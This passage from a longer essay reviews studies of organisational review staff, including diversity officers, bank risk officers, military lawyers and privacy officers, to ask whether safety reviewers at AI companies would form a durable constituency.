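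Eight men is a very small sample, and losing a foreman's job could turn anyone against management, regardless of how the job had affected their beliefs. An AI researcher who returns to model training after two years in review hasn't necessarily been demoted. Still, the pattern fits Lieberman's explanation, since the returned foremen were back with their old colleagues and doing their old daily work. If it also holds at AI developers, engineers who rotate through a company's review office probably won't keep its outlook for long after they return to their teams.

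If reviewers' attitudes come from their role, a company could replace every reviewer and the newcomers would gradually acquire the same outlook, as long as the job stayed the same. But the outlook would disappear if the company abolished the job or put it under a manager who wants quick approvals. This is nearly the reverse of the usual hope, that a safety constituency would outlast the procedure because the people have changed.

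Some evidence goes against each half of this. The values of the English police recruits described earlier did not shift further over nine months, so a demanding new role doesn't always change people, at least not quickly. Some changes also outlast the role. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) followed young German men from school onwards, when military service was still compulsory but they could do civilian service instead. Those who chose the army were already less agreeable (roughly, less warm and cooperative). After training they were lower still than a comparison group, and the difference remained five years later, when they were at university or in ordinary jobs. Agreeableness is a personality trait rather than a view about the right way to do a job, and basic training changes a person's life far more than a transfer to the review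 team does. Still, the study is larger and longer than Lieberman's, and it rules out any general claim that people simply revert after leaving a role.

On this evidence, a new role can shift a person's attitudes within a year or so, usually towards the views of the people they work for or alongside, whether or not those people care about safety. The best evidence on job-related views suggests that most of the change disappears when the person leaves the role, but that evidence comes from eight men in one factory.

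## Statistical studies of employers and banks that added review staff

Researchers who study whole organisations can follow hundreds of workplaces for decades, but they measure results, such as who became a manager or how far a bank's shares fell, and not what the review staff value. If results improve after an employer appoints reviewers, a committed constituency is one of several possible reasons.

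### Who became a manager

Many US employers have tried to get more women and black employees into management, and some have made a named person or committee responsible for it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Larger employers must report to the federal government each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in each broad type of job. The researchers matched these reports with a survey in which personnel managers said when, if ever, their workplace had adopted each of seven diversity programmes.

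Three of the programmes put somebody in charge of results. Under an affirmative action plan, an officer compared the workforce each year with the people available to hire and set written goals. Other employers appointed full-time diversity staff or formed a committee of people from different departments. Diversity training and diversity evaluations aimed to change line managers by teaching them about bias or grading them on their record. Networking and mentoring programmes tried to give women and black employees the contacts that white men often already had.

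Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, and allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. An employer that had always favoured diversity couldn't skew this comparison, because its attitude was the same before and after. The table shows how much each programme changed the odds that a manager came from a given group, averaged over the years the programme ran. (The odds are the share of managers from the group divided by the share from outside it.)

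| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
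| Mentoring programme | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the committee raised white women's share of management jobs from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent and black women's from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The effect for black women is the largest figure in the table, but it amounts to less than half a percentage point of all managers. The federal returns also count everyone above first-line supervisor as a manager, so the gains may all have come in the lowest ranks of management.

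Kalev and colleagues use Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling to explain the advantage of assigned responsibility. Line managers have quotas and budgets to meet, so they soon neglect a goal that everybody shares. Someone whose main job is that goal checks the figures every year and can go to a department that has fallen behind, whereas training leaves nobody in place to do this after it ends.

Training did better where somebody could follow it up. Federal contractors have to make a named official responsible for affirmative action. After training began at these employers, white women's odds rose 11 per cent and black men's rose 9 per cent. At other employers, white women's odds fell 9 per cent and black women's fell 11 per cent. Training was the most direct attempt in the study to change how people think, and it failed on its own. But a training course influences people much less than years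 in a review job, so this isn't strong evidence against socialisation.

The researchers checked whether employers had adopted these programmes when they were already becoming keener on diversity. They looked for signs of this in the two or three years before adoption and found it made little difference to the results. They also tested early adopters, whom other scholars had assumed were the most committed, and found the programmes worked no better for them than for later adopters. These checks cover the employers but not the diversity staff, many of whom probably cared about diversity before they took the job.

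It is less clear how the staff achieved these results. Earlier research had found that equal opportunity departments helped only indirectly, by expanding efforts to recruit women and minorities. Kalev and colleagues controlled for special recruitment and several other personnel policies, and diversity staff still made a difference. That finding is consistent with staff persistently arguing with line managers, as a constituency would. But a clerk who simply sent every department its figures once a year might have had a similar effect. In laboratory experiments that Kalev and colleagues cite, people showed less bias when they knew that someone would review their decisions, and this effect does not require the reviewer to care about reducing bias.

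The study's one finding that bears on survival is that the programmes worked about equally well in the 1970s, under Presidents Reagan and Bush, and from 1993 to 2002. Reagan's administration favoured deregulation, so their effect apparently didn't depend on an enthusiastic government. But outside backing never disappeared. Discrimination lawsuits raised the odds for all three groups, and federal compliance reviews raised them for white women and black men. Few employers dropped a programme, so there is little evidence about what diversity staff would have done without one.

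Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, later tracked more than 800 firms over more than three decades. They found that "paper" policies often backfired, while diversity task forces and manager-led recruitment and mentoring programmes were very effective. The 2006 article had already suggested that committees may work by making people from different departments take responsibility for the goal. If so, the most important supporters to win over may be line managers who sit on a committee for a few hours a month, rather than the specialists in the diversity office. A hostile chief executive would find it harder to remove supporters spread across the company than to close a department.

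### Chief risk officers and derivatives

Putting a named person in charge seems to have gone much worse in banking. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress and regulators tightened the rules on corporate risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the bank. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that these banks went on to hold more new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

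The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to a University of Toronto summary, banks with a chief risk officer were much more likely to make heavy use of swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between two parties. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. A bank that was trading more of everything would probably have increased its use of both groups.

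Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations. One is that risk experts had learned to seek profit. Risk managers rose to prominence in the turbulent 1980s and lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few bankers worried about catastrophe. They regained it by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. Their stated aim became to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken to earn it. By that standard, a bank operating well inside its limits is wasting capacity. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes risk officers shrinking the cushions that banks had kept for protection, because they believed the cushions did nothing for shareholders.

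This self-interest differs from the kind Krawiec saw in compliance staff. Dobbin said in a talk, UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), that compliance professionals usually over-comply, whereas risk officers advertised their ability to take the bank to the edge of the law without breaking it. On this account the banks did gain a constituency, but it favored well-priced risk.

The other explanation is moral licensing, the psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin extend it to organisations and suggest that once a bank had appointed a risk officer, the managers of its trading desks policed their own risk-taking less. The Toronto summary describes a slightly different effect, in which the appointment led everyone else to believe that risk was already being managed well. A trader might relax because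 the bank now seems virtuous or because checking has become somebody else's job, and figures on derivatives holdings can't show which.

In either case, the bank could become more dangerous even with a sincere and cautious risk officer, if the traders gave up more restraint than the officer added. A company might then build a safety constituency in its review office while losing an informal one among the people doing the risky work. Diversity committees may have avoided this problem because they gave line managers some of the responsibility.

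Both explanations assume that the appointments helped cause the rise in derivatives. But investors were pressing banks at the time for higher returns and modern risk management, and a bank that met both demands would show the same pattern even if the appointments had no effect. A bank planning to expand its derivatives business also has good reason to hire a risk officer first.

Mikes found in *Risk Management at Crunch Time* that some chief risk officers wanted to be an influential expert voice in major decisions, while others tried to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis and had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether Canadian risk officers had different professional aims or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

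### Risk officers with rank and pay

Having a risk officer reveals little about how much influence the officer has. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure that influence. They scored 72 listed bank groups, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets in 2007, for each year from 1994 to 2009. A bank's score rose if it had a chief risk officer, if the officer was an executive and one of the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay came close to the chief executive's. It also rose if the board's risk committee met more often than average and included an independent director with financial experience. The banks had a chief risk officer in about 81 per cent of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best paid in only about 21 per cent.

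Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, when a bank's own score was higher in one year, its tail risk also tended to be lower the next.

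This is the most encouraging of the banking results, but recent losses may make a bank more cautious, leading it both to promote its risk officer and to cut its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result. They still think that caution and controls both matter and are very hard to separate.

Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence from 1998 also points to selection, at the level of the whole bank. Russia's financial crisis that year hit some US banks much harder than others. The worst-hit banks had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. They think this fits a fairly rigid business model, or risk culture, that shapes both how much risk a bank takes and how much authority it gives to risk staff. In that case, a powerful risk office is partly a result of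 a bank's caution, and installing one in a reckless bank might achieve little.

### The Dodd-Frank thresholds

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act required listed bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and Federal Reserve rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used these thresholds as a natural experiment, a situation in which a rule happens to sort similar organisations into groups that researchers can compare.

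The study made two comparisons. Of the 52 banks in its sample that were above $10 billion both when Dodd-Frank passed and when regulators measured their size in 2014, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. The law forced only the 14 to add one. It also introduced stress tests and limits on trading, but these applied to both groups. Subtracting the change in risk at the 38 banks from the change at the 14 should therefore cancel out most of the law's other effects and leave the effect of the committee.

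The other comparison was between banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger must have a committee. If committees make banks safer, risk should drop suddenly at the threshold instead of changing gradually with size. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for such a drop among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets.

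The researchers found no effect of the committees in either comparison. Risk, measured by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell after 2010 in both groups. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had a committee, but the difference could be due to chance. In the other comparison, risk did not drop significantly at the threshold. Results for a measure of how likely banks were to default were less consistent, but they did not change the researchers' conclusion. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also reports no evidence that committees or risk officers affected bank risk.

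The evidence on chief risk officers is much thinner, because only 4 of the 23 banks above $50 billion lacked one when the law passed. Appointing one appeared to make these four riskier than the other 19, by 23 per cent of the median bank's risk, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more sharply in those years at the banks that already had risk officers, so it had further to fall afterwards, which probably made the four look worse by comparison. Only three usable banks had assets near $50 billion, too few to test for a drop in risk at that threshold.

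Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their annual documents to shareholders. The average rose from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The increase was no larger at banks that the law had forced to add a committee or an officer, and Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that it was unrelated to the two mandates. Word counts are a crude measure of what people care about, but the study has no more direct one.

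The result doesn't rule out a benefit from mandatory committees. Bank risk swung so widely in these years that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit at 14 banks. Some banks may also have cut their risks after looking more closely while others decided they could take more, and an average would hide both changes. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say that banks may have complied only symbolically, but they aren't sure how likely that is when federal supervisors watch banks so closely.

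The 14 banks may also have been the ones that needed a committee least. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a later article, argues that such committees don't benefit every bank. A small lender can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks, while a bank that trades complex derivatives needs specialists to judge whether its risk figures are reliable. Banks that adopted a committee only because of the law again showed no fall in risk. Those that had chosen one earlier had lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall. They also did better when the committee had more expertise in risk.

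The same article also draws on interviews with the chairs of 14 risk committees and concludes that the committees monitored actively and were not rubber stamps, although the chairs were describing their own work. The chairs also said that complying with regulations took up much of their time, which left less for other questions about risk. By 2018 more than half of listed banks below $10 billion also had a risk committee, although the mandate had never covered them. Some presumably found it useful, but Meyer and Rowan would also expect committees to spread once having one made a bank look respectable.

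### How far the bank studies agree

The Cleveland result is fairly easy to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so the differences among them came from rank, pay and the board committee. Dodd-Frank mainly required banks to create a committee or a post. A law can do that much more easily than it can make a chief executive listen to a risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues regard the two sets of findings as complementary, and suggest that other features of risk management may matter more than having the committee or the officer.

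Reporting lines may account for some of the difference. Under the Dodd-Frank rules, the risk officer had to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but the Cleveland researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether this happened. They cite earlier work finding that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Control over the officer's career probably matters too. According to Banking Dive, when James Lam chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive needed the committee's consent to hire or fire the risk officer or change the officer's pay. Lam thinks Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, lacked a strong and independent risk officer.

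Pay is harder to interpret. Ellul and Yerramilli compared the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's but left out the officer's shares and options. Their score reflects how senior the officer was, but not whether the officer would get richer if the bank took more risk. An officer with a high fixed salary and one whose bonus rises with trading profits could score the same. If Pernell, Jung and Dobbin are right about agendas, the two might behave very differently.

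The risk officer's rank does not explain why Ellul and Yerramilli's findings conflict with those of Pernell, Jung and Dobbin. Both teams studied large US banks over much the same years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that promoting the risk officer to the executive level was one of the factors associated with lower risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue that by promoting risk officers, banks gave power to people who then encouraged riskier derivatives.

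Part of the conflict may come from what each team measured. Derivatives can protect a bank as well as endanger it, so a bank could hold more of them and still have fewer days of very large stock losses. The teams' statistical adjustments may also matter. The Cleveland researchers borrowed Ellul and Yerramilli's long list of adjustments for differences between banks, and their version includes derivatives trading. If Ellul and Yerramilli made the same adjustment in their tail-risk results, they compared banks with similar amounts of derivatives trading, and would have missed much of the harm a risk officer did by encouraging more of it. That would narrow the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which team is right about the overall effect of a powerful risk officer.

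The effect of training is also unclear. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin blame an outlook that risk experts brought from their profession, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli treat experience in finance on the board committee as a strength. Both could be right if financial experts are useful for questioning a bank's traders but dangerous when they share the traders' goals. Testing this would require knowing what individual risk officers were trying to achieve, which a score based on rank, pay and meetings doesn't measure.

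The contrast between diversity staff and risk officers suggests that review staff also need a definition of success they cannot easily change. Diversity managers could not easily redefine success, because employers had to report the number of women and black managers to the government every year, and courts and federal reviewers could act on poor results. Risk officers had much more freedom to define good risk management, and by Pernell's account they settled on a definition that made them valuable to the chief executive. An AI company's review staff would have much of the same freedom if their stated task were to keep risk "acceptable".

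In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for a mandatory bank risk committee to $50 billion and relaxed the oversight of large banks more generally, which roughly tested whether risk staff would still restrain banks under looser rules. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2023), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, found that risk, profits and market value then rose at the large banks affected, while their compliance costs fell. The banks' risk staff evidently didn't prevent the increase in risk. They may have opposed it and lost, or they may have agreed that the old rules were too strict. The banks' accounts and share prices would look the same in both cases.

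## Interviews with military lawyers, compliance officers and AI ethics staff

Researchers can ask a bank's risk officers whether they fought or welcomed a looser rule. Such interviews are the most direct evidence of what review staff value, but it is easy to read too much into them. People tend to be generous about their own work, and samples rarely include those who gave up and left. Few researchers interview the same person twice, so even a frank interview seldom shows whether the job changed the person.

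### Lawyers deployed with combat troops

Dickinson (2010) interviewed twenty judge advocates for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* to find out what helps lawyers who travel with troops keep commanders within the law. Most of the twenty had served in Iraq, Afghanistan or both during the previous five years. Legal scholars had long argued about whether states obey international law, mostly without evidence from the people who apply it day to day.

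Dickinson associated effective advice with four features of the organisation. The lawyers worked closely with the commanders they advised, so they could influence plans that were still taking shape. They were committed to the laws of war. They also had a separate chain of command, through which a lawyer who lost an argument with a colonel could take the matter to a more senior lawyer. Finally, a soldier who ignored a lawyer's briefing risked punishment, because American military law makes it an offence to disobey an order or regulation and allows a commanding officer to impose lesser punishments without a trial.

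Dickinson took these features largely from organisation theory, including Taylor's book on environmental impact statements, and then looked for them in what the lawyers said. In the abstract, Dickinson claims only that the lawyers "appear to be most likely to function effectively" where such features are present. That caution seems right, because the study had no comparison group of units that had no lawyers or whose lawyers lacked a separate chain of command.

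Two of the features also conflict. The lawyers told Dickinson how important it was to convince soldiers and officers that they belonged to the same culture. Lawyers need that trust to hear about plans, but they may stop objecting to them if they belong too completely. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, highlights a story from Dickinson's interviews about a lawyer who "went native" and failed to report war crimes by members of the unit. A colleague explained that "his loyalty to the command trumped his ethical duty", and that he had been in combat with the people he should have reported.

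This is a failure of integration, and it resembles the case of Lieberman's union stewards, who changed little while they kept working beside the same people. But the story is also modest evidence that the other lawyers held the norm, because they volunteered something that reflected badly on their own corps and criticised the man for choosing his unit over the law. Criticising an absent colleague risks very little, though, so the story bears more on the norm test than on the cost test.

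Dickinson's sample probably makes the corps look better than it is. Many of the interviews took place at the Army's law school in Virginia, with the school's permission. Most of the interviewees had been judge advocates for about eight years and had returned for a second round of training, as people do when they intend to stay. Someone who had left in disgust after one tour in Iraq would not have been there. Dickinson found several others through people already in the study, who were likely to recommend their friends. Most of the article's interview citations refer to only eight of the twenty officers.

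All twenty interviewees were lawyers, so when one described talking a commander out of something, the study doesn't include the commander's account. It gives good reason to think that a committed group existed in 2007, and some idea of the conditions that helped it, but a single round of interviews can't separate selection from socialisation.

### Which law of war

The lawyers Dickinson interviewed were committed to the law, but lawyers disagree about what the laws of war are for. Luban, a philosopher and legal ethicist, argues that two professional cultures read the same treaties differently. Military lawyers tend to start from military necessity. They assume that wars happen, that armies fight them for serious reasons, and that the law can reduce suffering only to what fighting requires. Lawyers at humanitarian organisations start from human dignity and treat war as a failure that deserves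 no special deference. Luban calls these groups interpretive communities, meaning that the members of each share a sense of which readings of the law are reasonable and which are outrageous.

Disagreements between military and humanitarian lawyers often concern gaps in the treaties. In 1977 states agreed two additions to the Geneva Conventions. The first, for international wars, has detailed rules protecting civilians, including a ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The second, for civil wars, is much shorter. It forbids targeting civilians but leaves out most of the detail. To a military lawyer the omission looks deliberate, because governments wanted a free hand against rebels, and lawyers should not fill a gap that states left on purpose. The Red Cross's study of customary law, written by humanitarian lawyers, treats it as common sense that the fuller protections should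 apply in both kinds of war. It notes that in 2001 states extended a different treaty, on conventional weapons, to civil wars. A military lawyer can cite the same fact for the opposite conclusion, since states amended that treaty but not the 1977 ones.

The two groups also differ over who should judge a commander. In 2011 an international court convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina of war crimes and sentenced him to 24 years. Part of the case concerned twelve shells fired from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment block where the enemy commander lived. The judges accepted that disrupting the enemy commander's movements offered a definite military advantage, but they found the danger to civilians excessive. Military lawyers were appalled that judges had second-guessed an officer on such a decision. The appeal judges, who reversed the conviction, partly agreed with them.

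According to Luban, the military reading makes life easier for military lawyers. A judge advocate is an officer who shares the unit's mission but must sometimes tell a superior to stop, and may fear that combat soldiers don't see lawyers as real warriors. If the law gives commanders wide discretion, the lawyer has to say no less often. The military reading is also a respectable legal position, unlike the Justice Department's opinions on torture, which Luban considers bizarre, so a lawyer can adopt it without feeling like a sellout.

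If a whole profession settles on a reading of the rules that suits the people it advises, nobody inside it has anything to report. That possibility is more troubling for a safety constituency than the case of the lawyer who adopted his clients' outlook, because his colleagues could see that he had broken a rule. Luban proposes a rule of thumb: honest advice should come out about the same as it would if the client wanted the opposite result. This is a good test of an individual, and an AI company could apply it to a safety reviewer by asking whether the verdict would change if the executives were hoping to delay the launch. But a lawyer trained entirely in the military tradition could easily pass it while giving advice that the Red Cross would find shocking.

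Luban presents the match between organisations and legal outlooks as a conjecture, and didn't interview military lawyers to test it. Luban also faults some humanitarian lawyers for reading protections into the law that aren't there, or for presuming that civilian deaths are probably unlawful. Luban proposes that necessity, properly understood, already accounts for harm to civilians, because to call an attack necessary is to claim that its military advantage over a gentler alternative outweighs the additional harm to them. On this view, military lawyers could take humanitarian readings more seriously without giving up their starting point, and candour would require them at least to warn a commander when their reading is contested.

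The military reading is also flexible only up to a point. The senior military lawyers who objected to the interrogation policy in 2003 belonged to this culture, and they held out against civilian lawyers who had fewer scruples. A norm that gives commanders wide discretion can still rule some actions out. Reviewers at an AI company might likewise approve a series of debatable launches and still refuse a plainly reckless one. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the danger lies in the debatable cases.

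### Lawyers in the kill chain

Craig Jones, a political geographer, spent several years interviewing the lawyers who advise on air strikes, mainly in the American and Israeli militaries. Jones's book *The War Lawyers* (2020) is about their part in the "kill chain", the steps by which a military chooses, tracks and attacks a target. *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, Jones's Lieber Institute article summarising the research, reports more than 60 interviews with lawyers, commanders and other military staff.

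After US troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968, an Army investigation named poor training in the laws of war as one of many causes, and the Pentagon set up a programme to correct it. Many officers, however, believed that legal restrictions had helped lose the war. Military lawyers answered that many of the restrictions had been political, and that the law gave armies rights as well as duties. The lawyers often had to tell commanders "it was okay to do something the commanders had assumed was illegal."

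In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), an interview about the book, Jones describes how these lawyers coined the term "operational law" partly to distance their field from international law, which commanders distrusted. They presented law as a "force multiplier", something that makes an army more effective. This gained them much more access. During Vietnam, officers had locked the doors to keep lawyers out of the rooms where they chose targets. In the Gulf War of 1991, lawyers vetted planned targets systematically for the first time, and one lawyer later told Jones of advising on well over 1,000 operations in Afghanistan alone.

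The reviewers won their place by showing line managers that review was useful to them. Staff in any new review office are likely to be tempted to do the same, and this isn't dishonourable, since a lawyer who is present when decisions are made may prevent something terrible. But reviewers who owe their influence to being helpful will find it harder to oppose managers, and new reviewers learn the job from them.

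Lawyers in the room had more power than their advisory role gave them. Commanders kept asking them "can we go ahead?", as if the lawyer could grant permission. Jones (2021), in *Almost divine power*, quotes a lawyer who felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came for moral absolution as well as legal advice. Another described being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, lawyers and other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other, and the commander authorised the strike when all the paddles were green, which sometimes took seconds.

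The chaplain remark suggests a version of the moral licensing that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suspected in banks. A commander who might have hesitated over a strike may go ahead once a lawyer has approved it, because the lawyer seems to share the moral responsibility. But the lawyer may have answered only a narrow legal question, and neither may make the moral judgement if each relies on the other for it.

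Gregory (2021), in *Book Review*, describes the more radical part of Jones's argument, that lawyers who rule out some targets also establish which ones an army may hit, and that because the law is often unclear, they help to make it as they go. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law branch, said that "if you do something for long enough, the world will accept it." Reisner told Jones about inventing the phrase "armed conflict short of war" one evening to describe what Reisner considered a new legal situation, in which the army could use force that peacetime rules would forbid. Jones argues that other states, including the US and Britain, later used such Israeli legal ideas to justify their own targeted killings.

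Reisner was a senior reviewer who worked hard and creatively, and the result was more freedom for the people under review. Judged by effort or influence, the Israeli lawyers would look like a very successful constituency, but they pressed for an army that could fight lawfully, not necessarily one that would kill fewer people.

#### When commanders didn't listen

The same interviews also describe plenty of conflict. In Afghanistan, a lawyer advised a commander not to strike a convoy because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The lawyer called this advice "crystal clear". The commander ignored it, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting. In the 1991 Gulf War, a prominent Air Force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting team over what people called a personality clash. Jones reports that lawyers whose advice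 was unwelcome were often told to "stay in their lane". Some lawyers now suffer from post-traumatic stress or from guilt about strikes they approved.

These incidents count towards the cost test because the lawyers lost something by speaking. They also show that many of the penalties are informal, since a lawyer can be left out of a meeting without being fired. Lawyers told Jones that their involvement depended partly on getting along with commanders and on their own initiative, such as asking to attend meetings they hadn't been invited to. Some commanders kept a lawyer beside them day and night, while others preferred to reach one by pager.

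How well lawyers can review a strike also depends on how much time they have. Jones distinguishes planned strikes, which lawyers may review over weeks, from "dynamic" strikes on targets that appear suddenly, when the lawyers may have only minutes or be asleep on the other side of the base. About 85 per cent of the targets in the American-led campaign against Islamic State were dynamic. The lawyers were confident about the intelligence behind planned strikes but often admitted serious gaps in the intelligence behind dynamic ones. Most of the dangerous decisions can therefore go through a faster channel even when the review procedure is thorough and its staff are conscientious.

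#### Why two interview studies disagree

Dickinson and Jones interviewed similar people about similar work, but Dickinson saw lawyers helping armies to comply with international norms, while Jones saw them helping armies to kill in ways the law permits. Much of the disagreement is about what standard to judge the lawyers by. If the goal is compliance with the law of war as military lawyers read it, both sets of interviews are fairly encouraging. If the goal is fewer civilian deaths, neither settles much, because nobody knows how many strikes would have gone ahead if no lawyer had been involved, or how many commanders would have held back without a lawyer to reassure them.

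Jones may also have understated how much military lawyers restrain violence. A reviewer of *The War Lawyers* in *Society and Space* notes that Jones begins by saying the laws of war both enable and constrain violence, but then describes a form of law that "almost exclusively enables". The reviewer adds that Jones's lawyers seem to settle legal questions among themselves, with little sign of the rival lawyers who contest them. Amichai Cohen's study of the Israeli military's legal department, which Luban cites, found more resistance. It describes young lawyers who stood up to over-eager commanders and halted illegal operations, though one lawyer in the study said, "Our job is to let the army operate."

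Those two findings are compatible, because a lawyer can sincerely want the army to operate and still stop an operation that is clearly illegal. One of Jones's interviewees said good advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision", which means the lawyer enforces the legal limits but leaves decisions within them to the commander. All of this testimony predates the removal of the services' senior lawyers in 2025. Before then, an American lawyer who enforced those limits could expect support from superiors.

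### Affirmative action officers

Corporate reviewers have no uniform and usually no separate chain of command, and the law they apply is often much vaguer than the law of war. *Legal Ambiguity and the Politics of Compliance* (Edelman, Petterson, Chambliss and Erlanger, 1991) examines the officers responsible for affirmative action inside organisations, whose position its subtitle calls a dilemma. The administration that pays them wants to satisfy the law with little disruption, while the women and minority employees whom the law protects want results, and the law is unclear about what would count as enough.

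The law left so much open that the practical meaning of compliance depended partly on how the officer understood the job. An officer who identifies with the employees can treat a vague legal duty as a reason to ask for more, while one who identifies with the administration can treat it as a matter of keeping good records and avoiding complaints. Either could truthfully say that the organisation was complying. The complaint handlers in Edelman's other interviews seem closer to the second type, because they cared about fairness but tried mainly to settle matters smoothly.

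Affirmative action officers provide one of the few direct tests of whether an internal constituency survives when its government backing weakens. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, by Kelly and Dobbin, traces employers' programmes from 1961 to 1996. In the 1970s, active federal enforcement and uncertainty about what the law required led employers to hire anti-discrimination specialists. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but the programmes largely survived. Kelly and Dobbin argue that they did so because the specialists who ran them had become a constituency for them inside companies.

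This is close to what advocates of AI review hope for. The mandate created jobs for specialists, who kept the work going after the government lost interest. But they did this by renaming the programmes diversity management and justifying them as a way to make companies more efficient, rather than as compliance with civil rights law. They may have believed the new argument, or thought it was the only one their bosses would accept. As Krawiec would point out, they also had jobs to protect.

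Whatever the motive for changing the argument, a programme justified by efficiency is secure only while executives believe it improves efficiency. An AI safety office that survived a change of leadership by promising fewer embarrassing product failures might keep its budget but lose interest in dangers that would not embarrass the company in the next few years, and it would then fail the survival test.

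### Privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about vague law. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed corporate privacy officers and others in the field in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found that leading American firms, like German ones, had senior privacy officers who took part in decisions about strategy and products. They had expected less of the American firms because the US had no general privacy statute. In countries with more detailed rules, such as France and Spain, privacy staff were more often limited to handling registrations and paperwork.

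Their explanation is the combination of an unclear rule and a regulator willing to use it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in the 2000s it began applying that phrase to privacy in ways companies found hard to predict. State laws also required firms to tell customers when hackers had taken their data, so newspapers reported the failures. Companies needed someone who could guess what regulators, journalists and customers would object to next, which a junior lawyer with a checklist could not do. That person needed to see new products early. Privacy officers also had a growing professional association, through which they compared practices and agreed on what a responsible company did.

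Germany achieved a similar result through a law that required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and gave that officer some independence, including protection against dismissal. Officers in both countries therefore had outside backing, though in the United States it depended much more on how active the regulator was.

Edelman and Krawiec expect vague law to produce symbolic compliance. Judging by Bamberger and Mulligan's account, vagueness can also strengthen reviewers when an active regulator might reject a convenient reading, because the company then has reason to consult its privacy officer. Taylor's environmental analysts similarly depended on the threat of lawsuits. A privacy officer whose influence comes from a worried chief executive will lose it when the chief executive stops worrying.

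Bamberger and Mulligan also chose their American interviewees from people regarded as leaders by others in the field. This helps show what a strong privacy office looks like but gives little evidence of how common such offices are. Privacy officers with close access to the chief executive are also the most likely to believe that their office matters and to have practice in arguing that it does.

In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman compared what privacy officers said about their work with what engineers and designers said about theirs. The officers' broad ideas about customers' trust had mostly not reached the engineers and designers, who tended to think of privacy as security or as giving users notice. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with technology workers, internal documents and time spent inside companies, is much harsher.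 Waldman argues that privacy staff, many of whom consider themselves advocates for privacy, often end up serving their companies' interest in collecting data.

In Waldman's account, a company defines privacy as giving users notice and choices, so its privacy staff spend their days improving notices and settings. They also complete impact assessments, keep records and train colleagues. They learn to present a concern as a legal or commercial risk to the company, because that gets it heard. Each task is real work, and a person can do it conscientiously for years without asking whether the company should collect the data at all. Companies can then point to the office and its paperwork as proof that they take privacy seriously.

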